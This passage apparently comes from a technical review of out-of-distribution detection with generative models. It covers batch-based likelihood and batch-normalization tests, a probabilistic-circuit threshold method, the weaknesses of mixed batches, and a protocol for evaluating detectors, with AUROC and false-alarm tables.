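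Their test therefore measures the change. It places the new input in a batch of 64 made up of training images and other test images, and computes the input's log-likelihood with test images as 10% of the batch and again as 90%. The detection score is the absolute difference between the two, averaged over random batches. These are the AUROCs, where KMNIST consists of handwritten Japanese characters:

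| Model and training data | Outliers | Likelihood | Batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP, FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| RealNVP, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| RealNVP, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.72 | 0.98 |

Comparing these figures with those of single-input detectors would be misleading. The method gives each image its own detection score, but it tests each image of a house number alongside dozens of others, and most of the evidence comes from those other images.

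### A threshold without held-out data

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) calculates the cutoff for a batch from the model alone. A probabilistic circuit combines simple distributions over single variables into a distribution over many variables, using products and weighted averages. Each node is a distribution over some of the variables, so it gives its own likelihood for that part of an input.

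The method averages the likelihoods at selected nodes over the batch, then measures the distance between these averages and their expected values under the model. The structure of the circuit makes it possible to compute the expected values and the covariance matrix Σ exactly. For a batch of n inputs and a 5% false alarm rate, the approximate cutoff is

√[tr(Σ)/n + 1.645 · √(2 tr(Σ²))/n],

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If tr(Σ) = 2 and tr(Σ²) = 0.5, the cutoff is √(0.020 + 0.016) = 0.19 for a batch of 100 and half that for a batch of 400.

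Bhumika K and colleagues treated one class of a dataset as in-distribution and each of the others as outliers. The results below are averages over five datasets of tabular records, such as census data:

| Batch size | Outlier batches flagged | False alarms, samples from the model | False alarms, real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.6% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 6.6% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 6.1% | 17.8% |

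The false alarm rate stays close to the 5% target on samples from the model, but it increases with batch size on real in-distribution data, because larger batches make small differences between the data and the model detectable. A cutoff based on real held-out batches, as in the bootstrap test, would account for these differences.

The competing tests had higher false alarm rates on real data in batches of 1,000, up to 80.7% for the maximum mean discrepancy and 75.3% for typicality. But Bhumika K and colleagues gave those tests reference samples from the circuit too, so the comparison doesn't show how they perform with real held-out data.

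### Mixed batches

All these batch results assume that every input in a batch comes from the same source, which is often false in practice. Suppose a batch of 100 contains one outlier whose log-likelihood is five standard deviations from the average. The outlier moves the batch average by 0.05 standard deviations, while the average of an ordinary batch varies by 0.1. A typicality test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag the mixed batch about 8% of the time, but it would almost always flag the outlier if the outlier were tested alone.

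Different kinds of outlier can also cancel each other out. If a batch contains some house numbers with unusually high likelihoods and some noisy images with unusually low ones, its average likelihood may look normal. When the test does flag a mixed batch, someone still has to find the outliers in it.

Batch normalization has the same weakness. In a stream with 1% outliers, the 58 new images in a batch of 64 would include 0.6 outliers on average. When Song and colleagues compared the fixed training values with those from a batch that was only 15% outliers, the AUROC fell to 0.92 for RealNVP and 0.76 for PixelCNN++ on SVHN, and to 0.74 and 0.62 on ImageNet. Even this test is lenient, because the ordinary images came from batches without outliers. In a mixed batch, outliers also change the normalization for the ordinary images, which could cause false alarms.

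Batch tests therefore work best when the inputs share a source by design, such as photographs from one camera or readings from one sensor. For mixed traffic, it is better to compute a p-value for each input and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, or to count the small p-values. Among 100 ordinary inputs, about one should have a p-value of 0.01 or less, and five or more would by chance only 0.3% of the time. This count rises when there are several outliers, even if some have unusually high likelihoods and others unusually low ones.

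### A test protocol

An AUROC from one trained model and one pair of datasets is weak evidence that a detector works. Each of the following checks would change the conclusion in some published cases.

The combined detector is worth comparing with its best single statistic and with the plain likelihood, because either can outperform it. Bergamin and colleagues also applied their method to simple models trained on FashionMNIST, with MNIST as the outliers. For a mixture of 50 Gaussians, Fisher's method reached 0.769, far above typicality's 0.520, but the score statistic alone reached 0.878. For probabilistic principal component analysis, which describes images with a few linear patterns, the plain likelihood reached 0.973 and Fisher's method 0.964.

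Retraining the generative model several times and reporting the spread makes comparisons between detectors more reliable. Averaging over five training runs reversed the order of typicality and Fisher's method for the hierarchical VAE on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The standard deviation between runs was 0.003 for typicality and 0.014 for Fisher's method, so either one could easily come out ahead in a single run. Replication by another team is stronger evidence still. WAIC's original AUROC on SVHN was perfect, but when Song and colleagues tried to replicate it, they measured only 0.16 with RealNVP and 0.09 with PixelCNN++.

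Swapping the training and out-of-distribution datasets is a useful check because a detector that works in one direction can fail in the other. Nalisnick and colleagues tested a detector that measures how far a flow's latent vectors lie from the theoretical Gaussian shell. It flagged every batch of ten CIFAR-10 images when Glow was trained on SVHN, but only 19% of ten-image SVHN batches when Glow was trained on CIFAR-10.

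The test data should include near-OOD and corrupted inputs. The typicality test appears to do very well on batches of house numbers, but it misses most CIFAR-100 batches. Corrupted inputs can expose a different weakness, as they did for Bhuyan's DINOv2 detector, which does well on CIFAR-100.

It is best to prepare the outliers in the same way as the training data and to report the method used. The method of shrinking CelebA faces affects both the plain likelihood and the combined tests. For one Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihood's AUROC was 0.534 with bilinear interpolation, 0.756 with a sharper method called Lanczos, and 0.936 with nearest-neighbour interpolation. Bergamin and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why earlier papers disagreed on whether the likelihood fails with CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

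Some sources of outliers should stay unused until every setting is final. Bitterwolf and colleagues' SVHN-trained detector failed on uniform noise, which a test on SVHN alone would have missed. Smaller choices matter too. Bergamin and colleagues compared two versions of the diagonal Fisher matrix on SVHN, one of their main test sets, and kept the one that scored 0.730 rather than 0.718 with Fisher's method. The gain is too small to overturn their findings, but it is as large as many of the differences between methods in their tables.

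Finally, an evaluation should include the false alarm rate on real in-distribution data at the cutoff the deployed detector will use. On full-resolution MNIST, Bhumika K and colleagues found perfect or near-perfect detection at fairly small batch sizes. But with batches of 1,000, their test also flagged 82.3% of the in-distribution batches, against a target of 5%. The evaluation should also include the number of inputs or batches used to measure the rate, because even zero false alarms among 200 batches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.
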